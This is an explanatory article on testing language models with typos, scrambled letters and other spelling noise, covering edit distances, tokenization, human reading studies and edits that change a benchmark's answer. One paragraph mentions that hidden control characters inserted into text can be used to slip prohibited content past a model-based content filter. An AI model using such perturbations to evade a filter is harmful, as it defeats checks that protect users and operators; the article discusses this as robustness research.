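# Typos, scrambled letters and other spelling noise as tests of language model robustness

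## What a spelling-noise test measures

A spelling-noise test measures how well a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handles misspelled text. The tester takes a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), misspells only the questions, and runs the same model on both versions. The result is how far the score falls on the misspelled version. Researchers ran early tests of this kind on machine translation systems in 2017 and 2018 and have since turned to general-purpose language models.

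Spelling noise here means changes to a text's characters that leave its intended wording the same, such as typing slips, learners' misspellings and deliberate scrambling. It excludes synonyms, paraphrases and filler such as "um" because they change which words the text contains.

Take a school mathematics problem about cloth. It gives the amounts of fiber that go into a robe and then asks for the total number of bolts, which is three: two blue and one white. Papers on unrelated subjects reprint the problem as an example, among them *DRPO* (2025), on efficient reasoning, and *TIPS* (2026), on diffusion language models. Its first sentence could reach a model in any of these forms:

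| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. |
| Swap | A robe takes 2 botls of blue fiber and hlaf that much white fiber. |
| Keyboard substitution | A robe takes 2 bokts of blue fiber and halg that much white fiber. |
| Full scramble | A obre ksate 2 tlsbo fo leub brefi dna flah htta uhmc ethiw ribef. |

The swap exchanges two adjacent letters in both "bolts" and "half". The keyboard substitution replaces one letter in each of those words with one from a neighbouring key. The full scramble shuffles all the letters of every word, including the first and last.

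Most readers will arrive at three from the swapped sentence or the mistyped one without much trouble, but someone who had not just seen the clean version might well get stuck at "uhmc" in the scrambled one.

A spelling-noise test assumes that the noise leaves the correct answer unchanged and that a reader can still work out that answer from the noisy text. If both assumptions hold, the noisy text contains everything needed to answer, and a model that solves the clean problem but not the noisy one has failed at reading. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, rely on this reasoning when they describe their typos as preserving meaning and "transparent to human readers".

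The first premise is easy to break by accident. If a random edit turns the "2" into a "3", the correct answer becomes four and a half, and a model that gives that answer is marked wrong even though it read the text correctly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) guard against this by having their typo generator, MulTypo, skip digits and number words such as "three" and "hundred". They accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic. They also keep typos out of the instructions around each question, since a garbled instruction would change the task.

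A tester can check the second premise, that people can still read the altered text, only by asking people. The premise seems safe to assume when two letters in a sentence are swapped, but it plainly isn't when the text is fully scrambled. A low score on fully scrambled text may mean only that nobody could have read it.

Even with both premises in place, one wrong answer is weak evidence, because the model might have answered correctly if the same number of typos had been in other places. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw 1,000 questions from each benchmark and repeat the procedure with three random seeds, so that the result doesn't depend on a lucky sample of questions or a lucky placement of typos. The clean run is just as important, because a model that cannot do the arithmetic gets the robe problem wrong in every row of the table, and its failure on the misspelled rows has nothing to do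 with spelling.

### The four edits and edit distance

Testers build most artificial typos from four small edits. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, show them on the word "whale":

- insertion adds a character ("wxhale")
- deletion drops one ("whle")
- substitution puts another character in its place ("whalz")
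- transposition exchanges two neighbours ("wahle")

A swap is a transposition under a shorter name, and a keyboard substitution is a substitution that may draw only on nearby keys.

In 1964 Frederick Damerau reported that more than 80 per cent of the spelling errors he studied in an information-retrieval system came from a single insertion, deletion, substitution or transposition. A year later the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, working on error-correcting codes, defined the distance between two strings of symbols as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The Damerau–Levenshtein distance also counts a transposition as one edit. Measures of this kind are called edit distances, and the choice between them affects the count. Changing "noise" to "nosie" takes one edit if transpositions count and two if they don't, because the tester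 then has to replace both letters.

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) gives "iones" as a full scramble of "noise". Replacing the "n" with "i" gives "ioise", replacing the second "i" with "n" gives "ionse", and swapping the last two letters gives "iones". No shorter sequence of edits exists, so the Damerau–Levenshtein distance between the two words is three.

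Edit distance counts changes to letters and is only a rough guide to how much harder a word has become to read. Swapping two adjacent letters turns "from" into "form", which is also a real word, so a reader may not notice the error. The share of words altered is a separate measure. A text with one letter swap in every tenth word has the same share of altered words as a text with every tenth word fully scrambled, but the two are very different tests.

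### Artificial and natural noise

All the misspellings so far are artificial noise, also called synthetic noise, which a rule or a random process produces. Natural noise consists of errors that people made, which researchers collect from edit histories, learner essays or online text. Belinkov and Bisk used both. Their artificial noise included the swap, the keyboard substitution, the full scramble and a middle scramble. The middle scramble, which they took from a popular internet meme, shuffles every letter except the first and the last ("noise" becomes "nisoe"). Their natural noise came from corrections in Wikipedia's revision history for French and German, and from the writing of language learners for German and Czech.

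Human and randomly generated errors overlap. A hurried typist and a random process can both produce "nosie", and you can't tell from the word alone which one did. The two kinds differ in which errors occur and how often. The French corrections, for instance, mostly fix wrong accents, homophones and grammatical endings. These are plausible but incorrect forms that a program exchanging letters at random will rarely produce.

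Karpukhin and colleagues regard natural noise as closer to what a translation system receives in use, so they reserve it for testing. They also point out that it takes considerable effort to collect for each language, and that the mistakes people make vary between groups of writers and change over time. Artificial noise takes almost no effort to produce, works on any text, and lets the tester set the exact number and type of edits. MulTypo falls in between because it imitates typing on real keyboard layouts, but a program generates its errors, so they count as artificial here.

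### What a typo does to a model's input

A person who reads "develpoment" sees the eleven letters of "development" with two out of order. Most language models receive text as subword tokens, each often a word or part of one, rather than as letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list and passes the model a number for each.

The most common way of drawing up the list is byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text. Frequent words end up with an entry of their own, while rare words have to be put together from several. A misspelled word is nearly always a rare one. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, print what happens to "development", which has a token to itself when the spelling is right:

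| Text | Edit | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| development | none | development |
| develpoment | transposition | de / vel / p / oment |
| develoment | deletion | de / vel / oment |
| develfopment | insertion | dev / elf / op / ment |

After the transposition, the model gets four numbers instead of one, and none of them is the number for "development". The fragments may also have associations of their own, since "elf" is an English word unrelated to development. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives a similar example, in which "young" is one token but the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg".

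This is why an error that a reader barely notices could be serious for a model. The model may still recover the word, because the fragments contain all the letters, the surrounding sentence narrows down what the word can be, and a model trained on text with many typos may have learned to put such pieces back together. A spelling-noise test measures how well it does this.

Some models read single characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text) instead of subwords. A typo cannot break their tokens apart, but it still puts letters in an order that was rare in the training data.

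### Benchmarks and scores

Spelling noise can be added to any benchmark, but tests often use GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school math word problems written by people. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set and reserved roughly 1,000 of the problems for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The robe problem comes from this set. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K test problems that professional translators put into ten other languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The answers use the same numerals in every language.

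*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) explains that researchers like math word problems for studying reasoning because the operations are elementary and anyone can check the answer objectively. Both properties suit a noise test. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. For GSM8K, the scorer only has to compare the model's final number with the correct one, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) requires an exact match. A model that could not read the questions and guessed would get almost none right under that rule, but about half right on a yes/no benchmark.

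Strong models now solve nearly all of these problems in their clean form. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats the high scores on MGSM as a reason to move to harder mathematics. High scores are less of a drawback for a noise test, and arguably help, because if a model gets almost everything right on clean text, weak arithmetic can explain few of its errors on the misspelled version.

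Translation has no single correct answer, so testers need other measures. BLEU counts the runs of up to four words that the machine's output shares with a human translation. Testers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, and it can give credit for a good translation that uses different words. It also takes the source sentence as input, so testers working with misspelled text have to decide whether to supply the clean source or the noisy one.

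### What the tests are for

One purpose of a spelling-noise test is to forecast how a system will behave on the text its users type. Zhao and colleagues argue that most evaluations use clean input and therefore often overestimate real-world performance, since people type hurriedly into chatbots, translation tools and search engines. For a useful forecast, the noise should resemble those users' errors in both kind and amount. Scrambling every word is of little use here, because hardly anyone types that way.

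Realism matters less for stress-testing. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) study noise that someone adds deliberately and in bulk. They insert one to three invisible control characters after every character of an exam question. The question looks ordinary on the screen, but a student who copies it into a chatbot also pastes in the hidden characters. An examiner would want the model to fail on this text. The operator of an automatic content filter would want the model to read it correctly, since people may use the same method to get prohibited text past the filter.

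Other stress tests search for the edit that harms a given model most. Zhu and colleagues distinguish their work from such attacks. They place typos at random and describe the loss they measure as the loss to expect from ordinary typing and transcription errors. A model's worst-case loss can differ greatly from its average loss, so it would be a mistake to use the worst case as a forecast for everyday users.

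Researchers also use spelling noise to compare model designs. Belinkov and Bisk ran three translation systems on the same misspelled sentences. One read single characters, another read subwords, and the third built its representation of each word from the word's characters. In this kind of comparison, every system must get identical text. The noise doesn't have to match real typing, as long as it tests the part of the design that differs, which here was how each system turned letters into words.

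## How well people read misspelled and scrambled words

One famous piece of evidence that people can read noisy text is a paragraph that spread across the internet in September 2003, beginning "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy". It said that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place, because people read words as wholes. The paragraph's own words were scrambled this way, and it was remarkably easy to read.

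### The meme and its origin

The supposed Cambridge University finding probably came from a PhD thesis that Graham Rawlinson wrote at Nottingham University in 1976. Nobody at Cambridge University had done the research. Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a Cambridge institute with a large group studying language, heard of the finding only when a journalist asked a colleague where it came from. Rawlinson described his thesis in a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, reporting that shuffling the middle letters of words had "little or no effect" on whether skilled readers understood a text. One fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a whole page.

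Rawlinson (1976), in *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, ran about 16 experiments on adults and children. In some, he kept only the first and last letters of each word in place. In others, he kept the first two and last two, a milder treatment than the meme's. For comparison, he replaced the same letters with x's. He concluded that readers identify middle letters largely without regard to their position, while groups of letters matter at the beginnings and endings of words. This supports the meme on middle letters, but not the idea that people skip the letters and take in the whole word, since he also concluded that readers recognize words by identifying their letters.

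Davis and his colleagues attribute the meme's readability to its wording and to the particular way its letters are shuffled. Under its rule, two- and three-letter words cannot change, and a four-letter word can only have its two middle letters swapped. In the sentence about "a toatl mses", 8 of the 15 words are intact, and most of those are short grammatical words that show the sentence's structure. Several of the others have only two neighbouring letters swapped, as in "sitll" for "still". None of the scrambled words forms a different word, and "toatl" still sounds much like "total". The content is also predictable, so a reader who has understood half the sentence can guess much of the rest.

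Other text that obeys the same rule is much harder to read. Davis gives an example from a BBC News report that contains the phrase "magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet" (manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient). The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'*, a later version of his page, turns the meme's opening into "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery". Here the letters have moved further, the words sound different, and they contain distracting words such as "crag" and "dim".

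A program that shuffles middle letters at random will turn long words into scrambles like these far more often than into mild misspellings. If the eight inner letters of a ten-letter word are all different, they have 40,319 wrong orders, and only seven of those just swap two neighbouring letters. A few scrambles fit several words, as "sprehas" fits "sherpas", "shapers" and "seraphs". So the meme's readability is poor evidence that people can easily read a benchmark scrambled this way.

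### What a swap costs the reader

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured the cost with an eye tracker, a device that records where a reader looks and for how long. Thirty students at the University of Durham read eighty sentences. In the misspelled versions, every content word (a word such as a noun or verb that carries meaning) of more than four letters had two letters exchanged. That affected about 40 per cent of the words. The swaps fell inside the words, at their ends or at their beginnings:

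| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | – | – |
| Inside | probelm | 227 | 11% | 12% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% | 35% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 56% |

The last column follows from the speeds: at 163 words per minute a text takes 56 per cent longer than at 255. People often quote the 11 per cent figure alone, but it belongs to the mildest of the three conditions. (The researchers' manuscript puts that loss at 12 per cent, which matches the extra time and not the drop in speed.)

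The students' eyes also stopped more often, on average 13 times in a sentence with letters swapped at the beginnings of words, compared with 10.4 times in a normal sentence, and each stop lasted longer. The share of stops that followed a backward movement rose from 15 to 21.5 per cent.

The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, but half of them said there were a few words they hadn't understood. Because the short words and grammatical words were all intact, Rayner and colleagues think their figures underestimate how much harder it is to read text in which every word has a swap. The same group had found that swapping inner letters across the boundary between two meaningful parts of a word disrupts reading more than swapping them within one part. For example, "susnhine" is harder to read than "sunhsine".

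### Why substitutions are harder than swaps

A swap leaves all the letters of a word on the page, while a substitution removes at least one of them. Rayner and a co-author, Kaiser, had tested substitutions in 1975, and the later paper summarises how many times longer than normal the reading took:

| Position | Similar-looking letters | Dissimilar letters |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | pncblem: 2 times | prkylem: 3 times |
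| End | problnc: 2 times | problky: 3 times |
| Beginning | qroblem: 2.5 times | fyoblem: 4 times |

Comprehension suffered in all of these conditions except the one with similar-looking letters inside the word. The figures don't apply directly to substitutions made while typing, because most of these examples have two wrong letters and a typing slip usually produces one. Still, swapping letters inside words added about an eighth to reading time, while even the mildest substitutions doubled reading time.

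Experiments on single words have similar results. In a typical one, a string of letters flashes up for about a twentieth of a second, too briefly for people to notice it, and then a word appears. People press a button to indicate whether it is a real word. They recognise "judge" faster after "jugde" than after "junpe", in which two other letters replace the "d" and the "g". Psychologists call this the transposed-letter effect. When the misspelling itself is the word being judged, people also take longer to reject one with swapped letters than one with replaced letters, and are more likely to mistake it for a real word.

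Readers pick up some information about the next word before they look straight at it. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* (Lee, Pagán and colleagues, 2024) used this to test for the effect in whole sentences. While a reader was still looking at the word before "monkey", the screen showed the next word as "monkey", "mnokey" (letters swapped) or "mrekey" (letters substituted). The correct spelling appeared as soon as the reader's eyes crossed an invisible boundary. The preview with swapped letters disrupted recognition less than the one with substituted letters.

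Edit distance can miss this difference. "Jugde" and "junpe" are both two Levenshtein edits from "judge", though readers treat the first as much closer. Some theories of reading explain this by supposing that the mind records which letters come before which others, whether or not they are neighbours. "Farm" is then recorded as the pairs FA, FR, FM, AR, AM and RM. Swapping the middle letters to get "fram" keeps five of these pairs, while replacing them to get "folm" keeps only FM. "Uhmc", the full scramble of "much" in the robe problem, keeps three of its six pairs. On this account, a full scramble does more damage than a swap, even though both keep all the letters.

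The Cambridge unit favours a different explanation, in which a reader gathers uncertain evidence about letters and their order and stops as soon as one word fits well enough. A reader who can't yet tell "read" from "raed" can stop because only "read" is a word, but "salt" and "slat" are both words, so the reader needs more evidence about the letter order. Under both explanations, swaps should usually be easier to read than substitutions, so finding that a model performs worse with substitutions doesn't show that it differs from people.

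### The first and last letters

Belinkov and Bisk wrote that no evidence shows the first and last letters must stay in place for comprehension. The best evidence on this point appeared after their experiments. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, had 20 younger adults and 20 adults over 65 read short sentences in which every word of five or more letters had two adjacent letters swapped. The average time per sentence was:

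| Position of the swap | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 2.5 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Inside ("porblem") | 2.7 seconds (+9%) | 3.6 seconds (+14%) |
| End ("problme") | 3.2 seconds (+27%) | 4.0 seconds (+26%) |
| Beginning ("rpoblem") | 3.4 seconds (+36%) | 4.6 seconds (+47%) |

The order is the same as in the Durham experiment and holds for both age groups, but comprehension did not depend on where the swap fell. On average, participants answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly. Afterwards, they circled any word in the sentences that they didn't understand. Of the 40 participants, 31 circled none of the swapped words, and nobody circled more than two.

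So Belinkov and Bisk were right about comprehension, at least when two neighbouring letters are swapped. But their argument relied on people understanding fully scrambled words, in which every letter can move several places, and neither experiment tested anything that severe. A full scramble also moves the letters whose displacement slows readers most.

A word's first and last letters seem to matter for different reasons. Warrington and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Eisler in which # signs filled the spaces between words. The last letter then lost its advantage over the inner letters, which suggests that it is normally easier to see because it has a blank beside it. The first letter kept its advantage, perhaps because it does more than the others to narrow down the word, but researchers haven't settled on an explanation.

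Studies using other methods also suggest that a word's outer letters matter more than its inner ones. Guerard describes a 2003 study by Jordan and colleagues in which degrading the image of the first and last letters slowed reading more than degrading inner letters did. *Parafoveal Preprocessing of Word Initial Trigrams During Reading in Adults and Children* (Pagán, Blythe and Liversedge, 2016) cites earlier findings that readers are stricter about the position of a word's first letter than about the letters just after it.

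In a second experiment, Warrington and colleagues corrected each misspelled word once the reader's eyes had moved past it. Swaps at the beginning of a word were still the most disruptive, but they no longer disrupted older adults more than younger ones. The older group's extra difficulty had come from rereading words that were still misspelled. People reading a noisy benchmark question would also reread misspelled words, because they have to go back for the numbers.

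### What "readable" can mean

A tester who calls a noisy text readable may mean one of three very different things: that people understand it at their normal speed, that they understand it with extra effort, or that they can work it out like a puzzle.

Swapping just two letters inside each longer word slows reading by about a tenth, so even this text fails the standard of normal speed. People often don't notice the misspellings, so a tester who glances over the text and finds it easy to read can easily miss a slowdown that an eye tracker would detect. Zhu and colleagues imply something close to normal reading speed when they call their typos "transparent to human readers", but establishing this would require a timed comparison with the clean questions.

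Text with one letter swap per longer word meets the standard of understanding with effort, wherever the swap falls. But the evidence is limited, because the sentences in Warrington and colleagues' experiments had no more than 15 words, the questions were yes-or-no, and the instructions warned participants that letters might be mixed up. A mathematics problem is several sentences long, and one misread word can lead to a wrong answer. Participants may also have circled few words partly because they had already read the same sentences once.

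Working out a fully scrambled word is probably more like solving a puzzle than reading. As a check on the circling task, Warrington and colleagues added ten strings of random letters, and participants circled nine of them on average. One of the strings, "eoynam", happens to be an anagram of "yeoman", which a patient reader might eventually solve. One uncommon word doesn't prove much, but it suggests that a full scramble can be much harder to read than a swap.

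A model that fails on such a puzzle may just be poor at anagrams, though some models can decipher text that people can hardly read. To find out which standard a text meets, a tester could time a few dozen people on a sample of the clean and noisy questions and ask them to circle the words they can't make out.

### Other readers and other scripts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from skilled readers of English, many of them university students. Lee and colleagues gave 100 students and staff at the University of Southampton tests that included spelling, vocabulary and reading comprehension, and found that the scores were only very weakly related to the size of the transposed-letter effect. None of the participants had a known reading difficulty.

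Findings on children are less settled. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which children became more tolerant of misplaced letters as their reading improved. Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues (2024), in *Parafoveal Processing and Transposed‐Letter Effects in Developmental Dyslexic Reading*, cite Spanish experiments that suggest the opposite. In those experiments, seven-year-olds who saw "cholocate" were more likely than nine-year-olds or adults to read it aloud as "chocolate". One proposed reason is that young children know fewer words, so a rough match is enough to identify one.

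Kirkby and colleagues compared 18 dyslexic children, aged about ten, with children of the same age and with younger children at the same reading level. The preview of a word such as "nearly" was either correct, swapped ("enarly") or substituted ("acarly"). Both the dyslexic children and the others gained more from the swapped preview than from the substituted one. But on a measure that includes the time spent looking back before moving on, the swap disturbed the dyslexic children less than it did the others. The researchers attribute this to a less exact memory of how words are spelled, which makes dyslexic children less sensitive to a misplaced letter. In an earlier study, adults with dyslexia showed a smaller difference between swapped and substituted previews than other adults did.

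In these experiments, the correct spelling appeared before the reader looked directly at the word, whereas typos in a benchmark stay in place. The results therefore don't show how well dyslexic people cope with a page of typos, and the children's weaker reaction to a swap doesn't mean that noisy text is easier for them.

Swapping letters also slows down people reading French. In *Reading without spaces*, Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019) tested 32 native speakers on seven-word sentences, with two neighbouring consonants swapped in three of the words. Participants looked at the altered words for 67 milliseconds longer on average, even though the first two and last two letters of each word stayed in place. When the researchers also removed the spaces between words, the difference rose to 83 milliseconds.

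Thai has its own alphabet and normally puts no spaces between words. Mirault and colleagues cite a study in which swapped letters interfered with reading Thai too, about equally whether or not the researchers had added spaces. So the effect isn't limited to English, but its size could well differ between writing systems. A tester who misspells the Telugu or Chinese problems in MGSM would need readers of those languages to judge whether they are still legible.

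## When a spelling change removes information the answer needs

Readers recover a misspelled word from its letters and from the words around it. If neither settles which word the writer meant, the information is lost, even to a skilled reader. This can happen in text that looks ordinary. If a typo changes "15 pens" to "16 pens", for example, the reader won't notice the error.

### The noisy-channel rule

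Spelling correctors combine letters and context with the noisy-channel rule. It treats a misspelling as a correct word that passed through a noisy channel, such as a hurried typist, and came out altered. In 1990 Kernighan, Church and Gale of AT&T Bell Laboratories used it to rank corrections for words that a Unix spelling program had rejected. With context included, the rule is:

P(intended word | seen word, context) ∝ P(seen word | intended word) × P(intended word | context)

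P(seen word | intended word) is the chance that the intended word would appear as the seen word. P(intended word | context) is how likely the intended word is, judging only from the surrounding text. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so you get each candidate's probability by multiplying these two terms and dividing the result by the sum of the products for all candidates.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, apply the rule to the typo "acress". Based only on typing-error counts and word frequencies, "across" scores 2.8 and "actress" 2.7. But the typo appears between "versatile" and "whose", and those words make "actress" about 200 times more likely than "across".

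The calculation also works when the misspelling is a real word. Suppose a text contains "form", and the writer may have meant "form" or "from". Suppose also, using invented numbers, that people who mean "form" type it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and that people who mean "from" type "form" once in a thousand times.

| Sentence | Intended word | Chance of appearing as "form" | Chance in this context | Product | Probability |
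|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She moved here ___ Leeds | from | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 99.9% |
| | form | 0.95 | 0.000001 | 0.00000095 | 0.1% |
| The ___ field is empty | from | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.1% |
| | form | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 99.9% |

In the sentence about Leeds, the context outweighs the letters, so the reader recovers "from". The other sentence could be about the sender's address in an email or about a web form. Both words fit equally well, so the reader trusts the letters. That is usually sensible because people type most words correctly, but if the word is a typo, the reader can't tell.

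A noise test changes these odds, because a program that shuffles middle letters at random turns half of all "from"s into "form" and leaves half of all "form"s unchanged. The spelling is then no evidence for one word over the other. The reader can only guess which was meant in the sentence about the field, though the sentence about Leeds is as easy as before.

### Reordered letters and missing letters

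A shuffled word usually has fewer possible originals than one with a missing or replaced letter. Jurafsky and Martin list six words within one edit of "acress": "actress" (the typist dropped a letter), "cress" and "acres" (added one), "access" and "across" (replaced one), and "caress" (swapped two). If a reader knew that the tester only swaps neighbouring letters, "caress" would be the only candidate left. If the tester could put the letters in any order, "scares" would also be possible.

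Short words are the most likely to become other words through a typo, since many words are one edit away. Deleting any one letter of "boat" leaves a word ("oat", "bat", "bot" or "boa"), and typing the neighbouring "g" instead of "b" gives "goat".

Swaps can also produce real-word errors. One swap turns "united" into "untied", "martial" into "marital" and "three" into "there". In the robe problem, a swap in "bolts" could have given "blots" instead of "botls". That would do little harm, because "2 blots of fiber" makes no sense in context. Changing "Move three boxes into the van" to "Move there boxes into the van" does more harm, because most readers would take "there" for a misspelling of "their" and lose the number.

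Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of spelling errors produce valid English words, as in "fifteen minuets" for "fifteen minutes".

### How many words collapse

Scrambling the letters between the first and last makes "salt" and "slat" indistinguishable, and scrambling all the letters does the same to "listen" and "silent". In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) measured how common this effect, called collapse, is in English. They sorted either all the letters of each word or only those between the first and last into alphabetical order, instead of shuffling them at random. Words that a scramble could confuse then have identical spellings, so a program can count them.

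They did this to the British National Corpus, which has about 100 million words of British writing and speech and a vocabulary of 1,094,782 different forms. They then used BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in blanks, to test whether the collapsing words can be told apart from context. In each sentence with a collapsing word, they blanked out the word and checked whether BERT ranked the original above the words it collapses with.

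| | Middle letters sorted | All letters sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Words that collapse | 1,372 | 13,904 |
| Share of the vocabulary | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Average occurrences per collapsing word | 1,828 | 2,567 |
| Occurrences altogether | 2.5 million | 35.7 million |
| Sentences in the BERT test | 2.6 million | 36.2 million |
| BERT's accuracy | 96.58% | 97.01% |
| BERT's wrong choices | about 87,000 | about 1.1 million |

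Sperduti and Moreo conclude that collapsing words, which scrambling can make indistinguishable from other words, are relatively rare and that context is usually enough to distinguish them. Collapsing words are rare in the vocabulary, where each form counts once, but not in running text, where they make up about one word in forty when only the middle letters move and more than one in three when all the letters do. They include some of the most common words in English. For example, "who" has the same letters as "how", and "with" has the same letters as the rare word "whit".

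BERT's two accuracy figures are nearly equal, but it made about twelve times as many mistakes with all the letters sorted, because many more words then become identical to another word. Pairs in which one word is much more common than the other also make the task easier than it sounds. A program that always chose "with" over "whit" would almost never be wrong, even if it ignored the sentence. BERT did badly on some pairs that were closer in frequency. It was right about "spectre" (against "sceptre") 39 per cent of the time and about "premiss" (against "impress") 31 per cent. In "could you give me your number there?", it preferred "three" to "there".

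Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia. One learned from clean text, and the other two from text in which they had sorted either the middle letters or all the letters of every word with at least four. They scored the models on GLUE, a collection of tests of English understanding:

| Training text | Average score after 500,000 steps | Average score after 2 million steps |
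|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.712 | – |
| Middle letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

They infer that sorting the middle letters mostly hides information, which longer training can recover, while sorting all the letters destroys some of it. That seems plausible, but the final gap between the two is only 0.015, and the clean model had a quarter as much training. The loss was largest on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The clean model scored 0.195 there after 500,000 steps, while the model trained on sorted middle letters scored 0.106 and the one trained on fully sorted words scored 0.072.

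These models saw each word in one fixed spelling during training. Their scores are evidence about how much information survives in sorted text. The task is much harder for a model trained on ordinary text and tested on randomly scrambled text.

### When the context is garbled too

In the blank-filling test, BERT had clean words on both sides of the blank, but a reader of fully scrambled text has to work out those words as well. *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (2023), a study of errors in scanned documents, points out that a corrector that uses context depends on its own earlier guesses about the neighbouring words. A wrong guess about one word can therefore lead to a wrong guess about its neighbour.

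BERT also had the advantage of not having to find the word in doubt. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2014) shows how much that helps. The experiment replaced about one word in 200 of Wikipedia text with another real word one edit away, and used a model that predicts each word from the two before it. Given the original sentence and the altered one, the model picked the original 94.9 per cent of the time. When any word might be wrong, a setting that caught 77 per cent of the errors also changed more than four correct words for every error it caught, and a stricter setting caught only 41 per cent.

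Current language models are far better at correcting spelling errors than a trigram model from 2014, but some of that model's mistakes had little to do with its quality. For instance, it changed "billion" to "million", and Wilcox-O'Hearn suspects that such a case may be impossible to get right even with knowledge of the world. If a sentence makes equal sense with either number, a better model has no more basis for choosing between them.

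### Edits that change the answer

Numbers are the clearest case, because replacing one digit of a numeral with another always produces a valid numeral. By contrast, *How Difficult is it to Develop a Perfect Spell-checker?* defines the probability of a real-word error as the chance that a word turns into a different word in the lexicon, and for most words this chance is fairly small.

Take the question "How many pens are there in 4 boxes of 15 pens?" and a single edit to "15":

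| Edit | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 boxes of 15 pens | 60 |
| Neighbouring key | 4 boxes of 16 pens | 64 |
| Swap | 4 boxes of 51 pens | 204 |
| Deletion | 4 boxes of 5 pens | 20 |

The answer key still has 60, so the scorer would mark 64 as wrong even though it is correct for the altered problem, as with the altered "2" in the robe problem. A reader could recover the original number only from extra information elsewhere in the problem. If the text added that each box holds three rows of five, a careful reader would at least notice that something was wrong.

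Zhu and colleagues took GSM8K problems that a model had solved in clean form and swapped letters or digits in one word in ten, including numerals. The model then got 77 per cent of the problems wrong when a swap hit a numeral, and 33 per cent otherwise. Their explanation is that a quantity usually appears once and nothing else in the problem can replace it. That is surely right, but it also means that some of the answers marked wrong may be correct for the altered problem.

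Names cause similar trouble. Suppose a problem says Tim has 4 pens and Tom has 7, and asks how many Tim has. The letters "i" and "o" are neighbours on the keyboard, so one slip in the question changes the answer from 4 to 7. Even a harmless typo in a name is hard to repair, because context rarely favours one name over another. The corrector in Wilcox-O'Hearn's experiment made the opposite error, changing the correct names "Riddle" and "Beatty" to "Middle" and "Beauty".

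A one-letter change can reverse the answer to a yes/no question by removing a negation. "The shop is not open" becomes "The shop is now open" if a random substitution replaces the "t" with a "w". A generator that only substitutes neighbouring keys wouldn't produce that error, because the two letters are three keys apart. One that deletes letters could turn "None of the pens work" into "one of the pens work".

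Unit abbreviations are short, and many differ from another by one letter. On an English keyboard "n" is next to "m", so a typo can turn 5 mg (milligrams) into 5 ng (nanograms), a million times less.

In code, a changed letter in a function's name can stop a program from running, and a changed operator can make it compute something else. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) avoids this on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, by adding typos only to the docstring, the plain-language description of each function.

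Some questions are about spelling itself, which makes them unsuitable for a spelling-noise test. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) includes a task where models identify a misspelling, such as "farme" for "farmer". A typo in the correct word would leave two misspellings to choose from. *See the Text* (2025) asks models to unscramble single words, such as turning "nad" into "and". Swapping the first two letters of "nad" solves the puzzle, and most other edits make it unsolvable.

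### Protected strings

The usual remedy is to give the typo generator a list of strings it must not change. Zhao and colleagues' generator skips digits and number words. *Emergent retokenization symmetry* changes only letters, which protects digits but not number words such as "three".

Spelling correctors also have lists of things to leave unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin describe a Google system that never changes numbers, punctuation or single-letter words. A corrector has no evidence of what a wrong number should be, so leaving it alone is the safest choice.

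A list of words to protect from spelling changes may suit one benchmark but not another. For school mathematics, it would need ordinary number words, "half", "twice", "dozen", units and the names of the people in the problem. For yes/no questions, it would need "not", "never" and "none".

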